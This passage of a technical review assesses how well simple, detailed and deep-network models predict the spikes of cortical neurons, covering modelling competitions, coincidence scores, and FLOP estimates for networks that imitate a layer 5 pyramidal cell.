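An experimenter cuts a thin slice from a rat's or mouse's cortex, keeps it alive in a warm salt solution and attaches a glass electrode to the soma of one neuron. The electrode injects a current that rises and falls at random, to imitate the combined effect of many synapses, while the experimenter records the voltage. The experimenter then injects the same current several more times, a method known as frozen noise. A modeller fits a model to part of the recording and uses it to predict when the cell fired in the rest, from the current alone.

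Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, describe how a neuron's responses differ between repeats of the same input. Some spikes occur at the same time in every repeat, some go missing or shift by a few milliseconds, and others occur at completely different times.

The usual score is spike coincidence, divided by the cell's agreement with itself. Before that division, the formula is:

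Γ = (M − E) / [½ (1 − E/Nc)(Nc + Nm)], where E = 2Δ Nc Nm / T

Nc and Nm are the numbers of spikes fired by the cell and the model, M is the number of spikes that match to within Δ, and T is the length of the recording. E is the number of matches that random firing at the model's rate would produce. Suppose the cell and the model each fire 100 spikes in 10 seconds, and 60 match to within 4 milliseconds. Then E is 8 and Γ is 52/92, or 0.57. If the cell's repeats score 0.70 against each other, the scaled score is 0.57/0.70, or 0.81. Naud and Gerstner interpret this as the fraction of the predictable spikes that the model predicts.

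Scaling slightly favours models without randomness. If a cell has an 80 per cent chance of firing at each of 100 moments, two repeats share on average 64 of their 80 spikes, which gives a score of 0.8 if we ignore chance matches. A model that fires at all 100 moments matches 80 of the cell's spikes. The two trains average 90 spikes, so the model scores 0.89, or 111 per cent after scaling. A scaled score near 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model behaves just like the cell.

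### The modelling competitions

*The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the first two rounds, held in 2007 and 2008. The main challenge was to predict the spikes of a cortical pyramidal cell to within 2 milliseconds. In 2007 the experimenters injected a fluctuating current into the cell. At a real synapse, however, the current through the open channels depends on the cell's voltage. To imitate this, in 2008 they measured the voltage through one electrode and continually adjusted the current they injected through another.

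The 2009 round used a current from a simulation of six groups of neurons that changed their firing rates every 200 to 500 milliseconds. Modellers fitted their models to 38 seconds of recording and had to predict the next 22 seconds.

| Round | Input to the soma | Matching window | Plain leaky integrate-and-fire, scaled score | Best simple model, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Fluctuating current | 2 ms | Not listed | 82% |
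| 2008 | Fluctuating conductances | 2 ms | 48% | 91% |
| 2009 | Current from simulated neurons | 4 ms | At most 38% | 76% |

The 2007 score is for the adaptive exponential model, which ran outside the competition as a benchmark. The best official entry that year scored 72 per cent. The 2008 winner used different parameters for each test recording, but another entry scored 90 per cent, and Jolivet and colleagues regarded the two as joint winners.

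The 2009 winner added a moving threshold to an integrate-and-fire neuron. The threshold jumps after each spike and then falls back, as the sum of three parts that decay over 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. The modellers measured the membrane's time constant from the voltage recording and fixed the three decay times in advance. They then had to fit only the size of each part's jump, which they did by exhaustive search. Updating this model takes about 11 FLOPs per step, compared with 5 for the plain version.

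Nearly all the successful entries had a feature of this kind. After firing, a real pyramidal cell becomes harder to excite for a while, so its firing slows under strong input. A modeller can set a fixed threshold to give the right firing rate for one strength of input, but the rate will then be wrong for others. Jolivet and colleagues note that predicting the voltage between spikes is relatively easy, and that the hard part is predicting exactly when the spikes occur.

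Scaled and unscaled scores are easy to mix up. Gerstner and Naud (2009, *How good are neuron models*) report that the winner predicted 59.6 per cent of the pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6 per cent of an inhibitory cell's. These scores are probably unscaled, since a later chapter by Naud and Gerstner gives about 100 per cent for the inhibitory cell, and 76.2 per cent in one place and 71.6 in another for the pyramidal cell. If so, the 76.2 figure implies that the pyramidal cell's responses on repeated trials agreed with each other at about 78 per cent.

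This affects a range that Carlsmith quotes from another review by Naud and Gerstner, in which simple models predict 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons. The upper figure matches the 2007 benchmark. The lower figure may be the 59.6 per cent from 2009. If so, the scaled range would start above 70 per cent.

Few detailed models were entered in the competitions. In 2009 Gerstner and Naud reported that nobody had submitted a prediction from one, perhaps because the parameters are too hard to tune. Naud and Gerstner later described a very small number of biophysical entries, one of which arrived after the deadline and would have ranked third. Most of these entrants took the behaviour of each ion channel from published measurements and fitted only the channel densities at the soma. The late entry is weak evidence that detailed and simple models perform similarly on this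 test, since it is a single result and the test doesn't involve the dendrites.

One challenge in 2009 used a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The modellers knew the neuron's input from the retina. A threshold model predicted 90.5 per cent of its spikes, 11 per cent better than an earlier analysis of the same data. The test was possible because a single retinal cell can supply much of the input to a neuron there. A pyramidal cell in the cortex has thousands of inputs, and experimenters cannot record them all.

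### Injecting current into the dendrite as well

Two of the original four challenges also involved current injected into the dendrites, but they drew very few entries. In 2009 a threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite gave the best prediction for a layer 5 pyramidal cell with current at both the soma and the apical dendrite. The model scored 83.8 per cent after scaling.

Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, fully describe a similar experiment on layer 5 cells from young rats. One electrode was at the soma and the other 600 to 700 micrometres up the apical dendrite. The 72-second current sequence had six blocks. The strong noise went into only the dendrite in the first block, only the soma in the second, and both in the other four. The cell received the sequence 20 times, and the team analysed seven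 consecutive repeats, chosen because the cell responded consistently. They fitted the model to the first three blocks and tested it on the last three.

The model has a soma and a dendrite:

Cs dVs/dt = −gs(Vs − Es) + αm + Is + (adaptation current) + (filtered Id)

Cd dVd/dt = −gd(Vd − Ed) + g₁m + g₂x + Id + (pulse after each spike) + (filtered Is)

Is and Id are the injected currents. The variable m stands for a calcium current that switches on within about 7 milliseconds when the dendrite's voltage is high. The variable x follows m with a delay of about 50 milliseconds and drives an opposing potassium current, which ends the calcium spike. Each somatic spike sends a pulse of about 900 picoamperes into the dendrite for 2 milliseconds, to represent the spike that travels back up a real dendrite. Each somatic spike also raises the firing threshold by 2 millivolts, an effect that fades over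 about 27 milliseconds.

In this model, current injected into one compartment reaches the other through a filter, a curve that spreads its effect over time, whereas the two compartments in Pinsky and Rinzel's model exchange current through a fixed conductance. Current injected into the dendrite has its largest effect on the soma after 2 to 3 milliseconds. The model needs about 45 FLOPs per step, not counting the filters and the adaptation current.

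| | Spike coincidence, unscaled | Scaled by the cell's repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| The cell's repeats against each other | 68% | 100% |
| Two-compartment model | 50% | 72% |
| Model with a passive dendrite | 36% | 53% |

The scaled score of 72 per cent is close to the 76 per cent that the best model had reached with current at the soma alone. Most of the model's errors in somatic voltage came from extra or missing spikes. The model also reproduced a behaviour that Naud and colleagues hadn't fitted directly. In the model, five spikes at the soma set off a calcium response in the dendrite when they came faster than 138 a second. The threshold was 85 a second in one set of recordings and 105 in another.

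Naud and colleagues conclude that a model of these cells needs an active apical dendrite. They are probably right, but the comparison with the passive dendrite may exaggerate the benefit of the active one. The passive model fires at random, with a probability that depends on its input, whereas the two-compartment model fires whenever its voltage crosses the threshold. Random firing lowers coincidence scores, so some of the 14-point gap may come from this difference rather than from the dendrite.

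The model also overfitted somewhat, scoring better on the data used to fit it than on the test data. Each filter describes the effect of current injected at one spot, so synapses elsewhere on the dendritic tree would need their own filters. The model includes calcium spikes but not NMDA spikes, which the injected current presumably didn't trigger.

### A survey of 645 cells

Each competition tested only a few neurons. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted point neurons to Allen Institute recordings of 645 cells from mouse visual cortex. They started with the plain leaky integrate-and-fire model, added features in steps, and tested each version on three-second stretches of noise that they hadn't used for fitting.

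Their score is the share of the variance in spike timing that the model explains at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, divided by the share that the cell's own repeated responses explain. The table gives the median for each group of cells.

| Model | Excitatory cells | Inhibitory cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaky integrate-and-fire | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| 2. Model 1 with realistic reset rules, including a threshold that rises after a spike | 65.2% | 73.6% |
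| 3. Model 1 with slow currents after each spike | 67.5% | 80.7% |
| 4. Models 2 and 3 combined | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| 5. Model 4 with a threshold that also follows the voltage | 74.8% | 84.1% |

The plain model did far better here than in the competitions. A resolution of 10 milliseconds is more forgiving than a window of 2 or 4 milliseconds, and Teeter and colleagues tuned the threshold to each cell, whereas some competition figures come from off-the-shelf models. For excitatory cells, the fifth model scores only about 7 points higher than the first. The versions with reset rules needed an extra stimulus that only about 250 of the cells received, so the rows may differ partly because they cover different cells.

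The second model followed the voltage between spikes more closely than the first but predicted the spikes less well. Scores also varied widely from cell to cell. For excitatory cells, the fifth model's lower quartile was 47 per cent and its upper quartile 89 per cent. Gerstner and Naud similarly concluded from the competition that modellers have to tune the parameters for each neuron separately.

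*Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (2025) used the same Allen Institute collection and found that how consistently a neuron responds to frozen noise depends on its type. A scaled score of 75 per cent can therefore mean quite different numbers of correctly timed spikes in two cell types. *Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2022) compared five methods of fitting simple models, using the layer 5 cell recordings from the 2009 competition.

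### What the electrode leaves out

The standard experiment injects current at the soma, and this current replaces everything the dendrites do. A high score therefore doesn't show how much computation is needed to work out the somatic current from thousands of synapses. Brette and Gerstner's comparison with a detailed model has the same limit. The soma-and-dendrite experiments also inject current into the apical trunk, but only at a single point.

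A slice also lacks the constant background activity of living cortex, and in the Allen Institute recordings drugs blocked the remaining synapses as well. Background activity keeps many synaptic channels open, which changes the cell's electrical properties. The somatic compartment that Naud and colleagues fitted has a capacitance of 379 picofarads and a leak conductance of 22 nanosiemens, which give a time constant of about 17 milliseconds. Adding the average conductances from the 2008 competition, 12 nanosiemens of excitation and 5 of inhibition, would cut this to about 10 milliseconds. The effect of each input would then fade sooner, and a model fitted in a slice would have the wrong time constant for living cortex.

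The missing experiment would deliver a chosen pattern of spikes to thousands of synapses and record the neuron's output. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, said there is currently no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of synaptic input in space and time. Experimenters can release glutamate at individual spines, one after another, but they can't produce arbitrary patterns across the whole dendritic tree. Recordings from living animals give very little information about which synapses are active and when.

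In 2009 Gerstner and Naud expected that voltage imaging across the dendrites and light stimulation at many sites would together soon lead to detailed models that predict accurately. Sixteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues described brain models as "severely data-constrained". They added that recordings of ordinary activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need experiments that deliberately disturb the cells.

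### The same gap in the detailed models

Gerstner and Naud point out that a detailed model, unlike a threshold model, can predict what happens when the temperature changes or a drug blocks a channel. But the limits on recordings also apply to detailed models, which have many more parameters to determine. The competition entries ranged from about five parameters for the simplest models to nearly a hundred for the biophysical ones.

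*HippoUnit* (2021), which presents software for testing models of hippocampal cells, notes that the available data often don't directly determine the channel densities in each part of the cell. Modellers usually adjust these densities until a detailed model matches a chosen set of observations, typically a small part of what is known about the cell. *T2N as a new tool for robust electrophysiological modeling* (2017) states that most published models behave poorly outside the purpose they were built for. It attributes this partly to modellers adapting earlier models without knowing their limitations, and partly to their having too few targets to fit. The three public layer 5 models that failed simple tests are examples of this problem.

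Hay and colleagues fitted their layer 5 cell model to features averaged over several cells. A model can match those averages without predicting when a particular cell will fire under fluctuating input, which the competitions tested. Carlsmith reports that Shaul Druckmann did not think it obvious that such detailed models capture what a neuron does.

Simple and detailed models should differ most when thousands of synapses are active across the dendritic tree and NMDA receptors amplify some of their inputs. No experiment can yet check either kind of model under those conditions.

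## Deep networks trained to imitate a detailed pyramidal cell

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial neural networks to predict a pyramidal cell's output from its input, to find out how large a network must be to match the cell. They trained the networks on many recordings from a detailed simulation of the cell, where the experiment is easy to run. Nobody can yet run it on a real pyramidal cell. Preprints came out in 2019 and 2020, and the journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021. Its best-known network has seven layers and takes about 18 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Estimated from its number of compartments, the detailed simulation takes no more FLOPs than the network, although the network runs far faster.

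### The simulated cell and its inputs

Beniaguev and colleagues used the layer 5 cell model of Hay and colleagues unchanged and added 1,278 synaptic inputs, half of them excitatory. Each excitatory synapse has an AMPA conductance that decays over about 3 milliseconds and an NMDA conductance that decays over about 70 milliseconds.

The inputs fire at random, and longer segments receive more spikes. During each six-second simulation, the average rate stays constant for a while, then moves to a new value through a smoothing filter. For each simulation, the team drew the length of the constant stretches and the amount of smoothing from a range of 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, so some simulations contain fast fluctuations and others slow ones. If the synapses deliver as many spikes in total as the 10,000 real ones they stand for, about 16 spikes arrive per millisecond. The cell fires about once a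 second in response.

The team represented the input as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each synapse and a column for each millisecond. For every millisecond, the network takes the most recent columns and predicts the voltage at the soma and the probability that the cell fires. Training reduces a combined error on both, with the voltage counting about half as much as the spikes. The team trained each network for two to seven days on graphics chips and tested it on simulations not used in training.

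They tried two kinds of network. In a fully connected network, the first layer reads the whole window of recent input, and each later layer reads only the current output of the layer below. In a temporally convolutional network, each later layer reads a window of the current and past outputs of the layer below. Its units are called channels because each one produces a signal over time.

### From a point neuron to a whole dendritic tree

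Beniaguev and colleagues began with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a model they already understood, with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, learned to imitate it from 5,000 seconds of simulation. It predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9971, and its voltage was typically off by 1.23 millivolts.

The unit's weights were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank exponentially for inputs further in the past. The team could estimate the neuron's membrane time constant from this decay, so the network had learned how the neuron works as well as how to reproduce its output.

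The layer 5 cell model was much harder to imitate. A thorough search of deep and wide fully connected networks found no good fit. A temporally convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels fit well, with a spike AUC of 0.9911. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the somatic voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Together, these figures mean that the cell's voltage usually deviated from its mean by only about 3 millivolts.

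In the published version, Beniaguev and colleagues report that a good fit takes five to eight layers, rather than giving a single depth. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four (*How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, 2021).

Some of the first layer's channels respond to input on the basal dendrites and the side branches of the apical trunk, but not the tuft. Others respond mainly to the tuft, and their weights extend further back in time, which suggests that the exact timing of tuft input matters less. Many channels respond most strongly when synapses fire in a particular order along a branch. The published paper describes this as matching the input against a set of templates in space and time.

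### Removing the NMDA receptors

To find out what makes the cell hard to imitate, the team removed the NMDA conductance and raised the number of input spikes to keep the cell firing about once a second. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units then did as well as the seven-layer network had on the complete cell. It reached an AUC of 0.9913 and explained 95.0 per cent of the voltage variance. A similar network trained on the cell with NMDA receptors reached an AUC of only 0.9769.

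In each second, a network with an AUC of 0.9769 gives a higher score to about 23 silent milliseconds than to the average spike, compared with about 9 for a network with an AUC of 0.9911.

The one-layer network may have struggled partly because it read only the last 43 milliseconds of input. An NMDA conductance that decays with a time constant of 70 milliseconds still has about 54 per cent of its strength after 43. The short window is unlikely to explain everything, because the cell with NMDA receptors still needed substantially larger networks when the team varied depth, width and window length together and kept the best network at each setting.

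The experiment removes two properties of the receptor at once, its voltage dependence and its slow decay. Beniaguev and colleagues emphasise the voltage dependence, while Shaul Druckmann, in conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy, attributes the added complexity to the slow decay. Testing an AMPA-like synapse with a 70-millisecond decay would separate the two effects, but the study did not include this test.

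When the simulated cell had no NMDA receptors, the network also gave the synapses on the apical tuft essentially no weight, even though the cell still produced occasional calcium spikes. Tuft input hardly affected whether the cell fired, so the smaller network's task was easier partly because it didn't have to model a large share of the dendritic tree.

The cell without NMDA receptors was still more complex than a point neuron. A single hidden unit could imitate the integrate-and-fire model but not this cell, while a network with four convolutional layers of 64 channels raised the AUC to 0.9959. Accuracy rose further when the team also removed the SK channel, a potassium channel that calcium opens. This is probably because the channel makes the cell's response depend on its own recent spikes, which the network does not receive as input.

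A network with only four hidden units was enough to predict the somatic voltage of a model mouse layer 2/3 cell when the input came from nine excitatory synapses along a single basal branch with NMDA receptors. One unit sums recent input near the soma, another sums recent input near the tip, and a third responds to synapses that fire in sequence from the tip inwards. The fourth responds to prolonged activity near the tip together with precisely timed input closer to the soma.

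The team then activated the nine synapses one at a time, 5 milliseconds apart, in different orders, a pattern that would rarely occur in the random training data. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose.

The cell has many branches, and their effects on one another and on the soma depend on the voltage everywhere else in the tree. These interactions may be why the whole cell needs a deep network, since the difficulty of imitating any one branch doesn't explain it.

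### Counting the network's operations

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the seven-layer network from its published code, and Beniaguev told him that the estimate looked about right. Every channel in the first layer reads 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds. Every channel in a later layer reads the 128 channels below it over 35 milliseconds. The program can store past outputs, so for each new millisecond it computes one new value per channel:

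- The first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.73 million multiply-accumulates.
- The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.44 million.

The network uses a total of 9.17 million multiply-accumulates, or 18.3 million FLOPs, per simulated millisecond, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell. Carlsmith's summary table lists 10⁷ FLOPs per millisecond, which is close to the number of multiply-accumulates and about half the number of FLOPs.

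Depth has little effect on this total because the first layer accounts for 62 per cent of it. Five layers of 128 channels would take 16 million FLOPs and eight would take 19.5 million. Width matters more, as seven layers of 256 channels would take 50 million.

The FLOP count also depends on how the total time window is divided among the layers. Beniaguev and colleagues found that this division did not affect accuracy, and they gave the first layer a longer window mainly to make its weights easier to look at. Seven layers of 35 milliseconds cover 239 milliseconds in all. The network would take about 8 million FLOPs if the first layer covered a single millisecond of that window and the others shared the rest, and about 78 million if the first layer covered all of it. Accuracy might change at these extremes, but Carlsmith's figure clearly depends on a choice that has little to do with the cell.

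Nearly all of the first layer's inputs are zeros, so a program can also skip most of that layer's work. At 16 spikes per millisecond, a 35-millisecond window contains about 560 spikes among 44,730 entries. Each spike adds one weight to each of the 128 channels, without multiplication because every input is either zero or one. The first layer then takes about 72,000 FLOPs instead of 11.5 million.

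The table gives both counts. The last column counts weights only where a spike arrived, using the same input rates for the two networks that imitate the complete cell.

| Network | Cell it imitates | Spike AUC | FLOPs per ms, full count | FLOPs per ms, counting only spikes in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, 80 ms window | Integrate-and-fire, 100 synapses | 0.9971 | 16,000 | About 26 |
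| 1 layer of 128, 43 ms window | Layer 5 cell | 0.9769 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 7 layers of 128, 35 ms windows | Layer 5 cell | 0.9911 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁶ |

When operations on zeros are counted, the seven-layer network takes only 30 per cent more FLOPs than the one-layer network that failed. When the program skips them, the seven-layer network takes about 80 times as many FLOPs as the one-layer network, because its later layers process continuous signals that are rarely zero. The extra depth needed to imitate the effects of NMDA receptors therefore greatly increases the FLOP count only in a program that already handles spikes efficiently.

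The detailed simulation takes about 6.4 million FLOPs per millisecond by the earlier count, or 2.7 to 23 million under other assumptions. The seven-layer network takes about the same number if it skips multiplications by zero, and three times as many if it does not. Beniaguev and colleagues say the network substantially reduces the computational resources needed, but their evidence is how fast it ran.

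The network also needs about 37 megabytes of memory for its roughly 9.2 million weights, at four bytes each, compared with about 200 kilobytes for the 10,000 synapses of a cell in a large simulation. Cells of the same type could share most of these weights. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in a real cell would change only the input layer of its equivalent network, and that the deeper weights stay fixed because they describe how that type of cell works.

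### "About 1,000 artificial neurons"

Quanta Magazine reported that in most of the networks, one biological neuron was equivalent to about 1,000 artificial ones, and most people who have heard of the study know it by this number. *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, from the team's own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), gives 600 to 900. Five layers of 128 units contain 640 units and seven contain 896, both within that range.

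These figures count units, which vary in size. Each unit in the seven-layer network has about 10,000 weights on average, roughly as many as a pyramidal cell has synapses, and the network computes every unit's output 1,000 times a second. By the earlier count, a simple point neuron with 10,000 synapses takes about 20 FLOPs per millisecond. The network takes about 900,000 times as many on the full count, so multiplying a point neuron's compute by 1,000 would underestimate the network's compute by a factor of about 900.

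London cautioned Quanta Magazine against concluding that a biological neuron is exactly 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. He said the relationship between the number of layers and complexity isn't obvious, and that it is unclear how much is gained by going from four layers to five. A single very wide layer might also imitate the neuron, though it would probably need far more data and training time.

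### The 2,000-fold speed-up

The 2019 preprint reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation, while the 2020 version reported a speedup of "several orders of magnitude". Carlsmith used the 2019 figure to estimate the compute needed to simulate the detailed layer 5 cell model. He multiplied the network's 10⁷ FLOPs per millisecond by about 1,000 to get 10¹⁰ FLOPs per millisecond, an estimate he called very loose.

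The calculation assumes that both programs perform the same number of FLOPs per second. In general:

speed-up = (FLOPs of the simulation ÷ FLOPs of the network) × (FLOP/s the network achieves ÷ FLOP/s the simulation achieves)

Carlsmith's estimate sets the second ratio to 1. But the network consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very efficiently, while a conventional neuron simulator runs a long sequence of small steps on an ordinary processor.

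Measurements by Amsalem and colleagues give a rough idea of the second ratio. Their detailed layer 5 cell took 58 seconds per simulated second. By the earlier count, that simulation takes about 9.7 million FLOPs per millisecond, so the processor achieved about 1.7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A network that ran 2,000 times faster would take 0.029 seconds per simulated second, which requires about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is less than 1 per cent of the peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, one of the graphics chips that Beniaguev and colleagues used for training.

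The two groups used different inputs and possibly quite different computers, so this calculation can't explain the exact figure of 2,000. But it shows that a network could run 2,000 times faster than the simulation while performing about twice as many FLOPs.

Counting compartments tests Carlsmith's estimate more directly. The simulation makes 25,560 segment updates per millisecond, so 10¹⁰ FLOPs would be about 390,000 per update, compared with 250 to 900 FLOPs by the earlier count. At 35 FLOPs per gate, 390,000 FLOPs would be enough for more than 11,000 gates in each segment, but the model has at most about 24. The estimate of 10¹⁰ is therefore too high by a factor of roughly 400 to 4,000.

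Another advantage of the network, which doesn't depend on the chip, is that it computes each output from the input alone, without using its own earlier outputs. A program can therefore calculate every millisecond of a six-second simulation at the same time, whereas the detailed simulation must finish each 0.025-millisecond step before it begins the next. The network would lose part of this advantage in a brain simulation because one cell's output is another cell's input. A program could compute only as far ahead as the shortest delay between connected cells, though it could still process many cells in parallel.

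### Objections to the study

Beniaguev and colleagues say the size of their network is only an upper bound on the size needed. A much smaller network might exist that training failed to find, and they searched only fully connected and temporally convolutional designs. In both designs, every unit in the first layer receives input from every synapse, whereas a real branch receives input only from its own. The team released its simulated inputs and outputs, trained networks and code to help others look for better designs. London told Quanta Magazine that the team had tried many architectures and "mostly failed". This is evidence that the problem is hard for these methods, but not that it is hard for all methods. Researchers later matched the same cell with much smaller recurrent networks.

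The integrate-and-fire test suggests how loose the bound could be. Simulating that neuron directly takes about 5 FLOPs per millisecond, while the network that imitates it takes 16,000, about 3,000 times as many, if multiplications by zero are counted. The direct simulation stores a voltage and updates it, but the network has no memory and must add up the last 80 milliseconds of input again at every step. Skipping the multiplications by zero cuts the network's count to about 26 FLOPs, still several times as many as the direct simulation.

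*It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that part of the network's size may be overhead from translating one kind of system into another, and that this overhead might not grow in proportion to the size of the simulated brain. The post also proposes the reverse test, simulating artificial neurons with models of biological ones. If that took many biological neurons per artificial one, the size of an imitation would be weak evidence of which system is more powerful.

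The true requirement might be higher because the inputs were random. According to Druckmann, many dendritic nonlinearities have stronger effects when nearby synapses fire at about the same time, and there is evidence that inputs cluster in living animals. Random inputs spread evenly over the tree would then make the cell behave more simply than it really does. The published paper reports that the network also generalised well to inputs far outside its training data, and the test on the single branch supports this, but this doesn't show that the network would work on the patterns real cells receive. Real inputs might also be less varied than random ones, in which case a smaller network could suffice.

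The network's score of 0.99 is an AUC, not the 99 per cent accuracy at the level of milliseconds that Quanta Magazine reported. The cell fires in only about one millisecond in a thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9 per cent of milliseconds. The team turned the network's scores into spikes using a threshold that gives a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms a second for a cell that fires about once a second.

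Beniaguev and colleagues point out that counting exact matches can also be too strict. A network that reproduced the whole spike train one millisecond late would score no correct spikes, even though its prediction was very good. They therefore also compared the timing of the predicted and simulated spikes, which lined up closely. Some of the two false alarms a second are probably near misses. A spike coincidence score with a window of 2 or 4 milliseconds, like those from the modelling competitions, would have shown how many.

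The accuracy target is also a choice. Carlsmith notes that the network has to predict the voltage and individual spikes very precisely. If other cells respond mainly to firing rates, or to spikes within a 10-millisecond window, the network is reproducing detail that the brain does not use.

All of these scores compare the network with another model. Neuroscientist Grace Lindsay made this point to Quanta Magazine, which added that real neurons might be even more complex. Druckmann gave the example of calcium, which most detailed models represent simply as a concentration, although in a real cell it moves around and affects channels elsewhere. He thought including more features like this might require many more layers. He said 10 layers would be manageable but 500 would not, and nobody knows the true number.

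An error in the layer 5 cell model could also lower the requirement. Hay and colleagues fitted the cell without any synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues then added a standard model of NMDA receptors, which account for most of the network's depth, and gave every excitatory synapse the same peak NMDA conductance. If real synapses on this cell have weaker NMDA currents, or if the receptors are less common in some parts of the dendritic tree, the cell might behave more like the version without NMDA receptors, which a network with one hidden layer could imitate.

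### Human and rat cells

Members of the same group have since applied the method to human neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Ido Aizenbud and colleagues trained networks of different depths to imitate detailed models of human and rat layer 2/3 pyramidal cells. Deeper networks had a higher spike AUC for both species, but the score stayed lower for the human cell than for the rat cell. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the human cell is more complex and consistently needs a deeper network.

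Much of the difference could come from size. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives the average total dendritic length of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell as 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents, with large variation in both. A longer tree has more places where inputs can interact, so a network of the same size has more to learn. The result would be stronger evidence of a special human property if the human cell were still harder to imitate than a rodent cell with the same total dendritic length.

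Because of its extra length, the human cell would have about 580 compartments of 20 micrometres, compared with about 275 for the rodent cell. If the channels are similar, simulating the human cell in detail takes about twice as many FLOPs as simulating the rodent cell, but slightly fewer than simulating the rat layer 5 cell, which has 12.7 millimetres of dendrite. Compute estimates that apply the layer 5 figure to every human neuron therefore aren't necessarily too low for layer 2/3.

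Another way to compare the cells is to count how many NMDA spikes their dendrites can produce at once without affecting each other. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes this count as an index of complexity. It describes the index as a lower bound, because the number of separate units would be closer to the number of branches if the spikes didn't have to occur at the same moment. Shapira and colleagues report about 25 for the human layer 2/3 cell and 14 for the rat cell, a ratio close to that of their dendritic lengths.

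The two measures give very different compute estimates. A two-layer network with 25 branches, updated every millisecond, takes about 300 FLOPs per millisecond for 10,000 synapses firing once a second. A seven-layer convolutional network takes about 60,000 times as many. We can't tell from either figure how much compute is needed to simulate a human cell, because nobody has shown that 25 branch functions predict individual spikes, and the convolutional network may be far larger than necessary.

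## Smaller recurrent networks that imitate the same cell

The seven-layer convolutional network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained has no memory, so it reprocesses the recent input for every millisecond it predicts. Recurrent networks carry a state forward from one millisecond to the next and imitate the same simulated cell with far fewer weights. The smallest successful one has 5,329 weights, compared with about 9.2 million in the convolutional network, and it can run on about 5,000 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. Other stand-in networks run very fast on graphics chips but probably perform at least as many operations as the detailed simulation.

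### The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network needed millions of weights because its design suits a neuron badly. Their own model follows the general plan of a cell. Synapses respond to spikes, a small network plays the part of the dendritic tree, and a set of slowly fading memory units stores the result. The model repeats four calculations every millisecond:

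1. Each synapse has a trace, s, that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades: s ← κₛs + wx
2. A small network, F, reads all the traces and memory units and proposes an update, p, for each memory unit: p = tanh(F(s, κₘm))
3. Each memory unit, m, fades at its own rate and adds its update: m ← κₘm + λ(1 − κₘ)p
4. One weighted sum of the memory units gives the voltage at the soma, and another gives the spike score.

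The input x is 1 for an excitatory spike, −1 for an inhibitory spike and 0 otherwise, and w is the synapse's weight. Each κ equals exp(−1/τ), where τ is a time constant in milliseconds. Each trace has a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so it loses 18 per cent of its value every millisecond. Training sets the time constants of the memory units. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds loses about 4 per cent of its value every millisecond.

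The network F has one hidden layer, with twice as many hidden units as memory units. In the standard version, with 20 memory units, each of the 40 hidden units takes its own weighted sum of the 1,278 traces and 20 memory values, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The tanh function keeps every proposed update between −1 and 1, which stops the memory from growing without limit. The factor λ, set to 10, lets the memory change quickly. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds can move by up to 0.39 in one millisecond, compared with 0.04 without it.

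Because F also takes the memory units as input, the effect of a spike can depend on what happened earlier, as in a real dendrite. With a single memory unit and no hidden layer, the model is close to an integrate-and-fire neuron without the reset. Spieler and colleagues found that this version can accurately imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

### The same cell at the same standard

Spieler and colleagues trained the model on the simulated inputs and outputs that Beniaguev's team had released, and counted a spike AUC of 0.991 as a good fit. They also trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. The table compares the convolutional network with the smallest LSTM that reached this score, the smallest standard version of the new model that reached it, and that same version with its inputs first summed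 by branch. The FLOP counts for the recurrent networks are Spieler and colleagues' totals divided by the 500 milliseconds in each sample.

| Network | Weights and other trained parameters | Spike AUC | Typical voltage error (mV) | FLOPs per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 0.71 | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| LSTM, 50 units | 266,000 | 0.9913 | 0.64 | 5.3 × 10⁵ |
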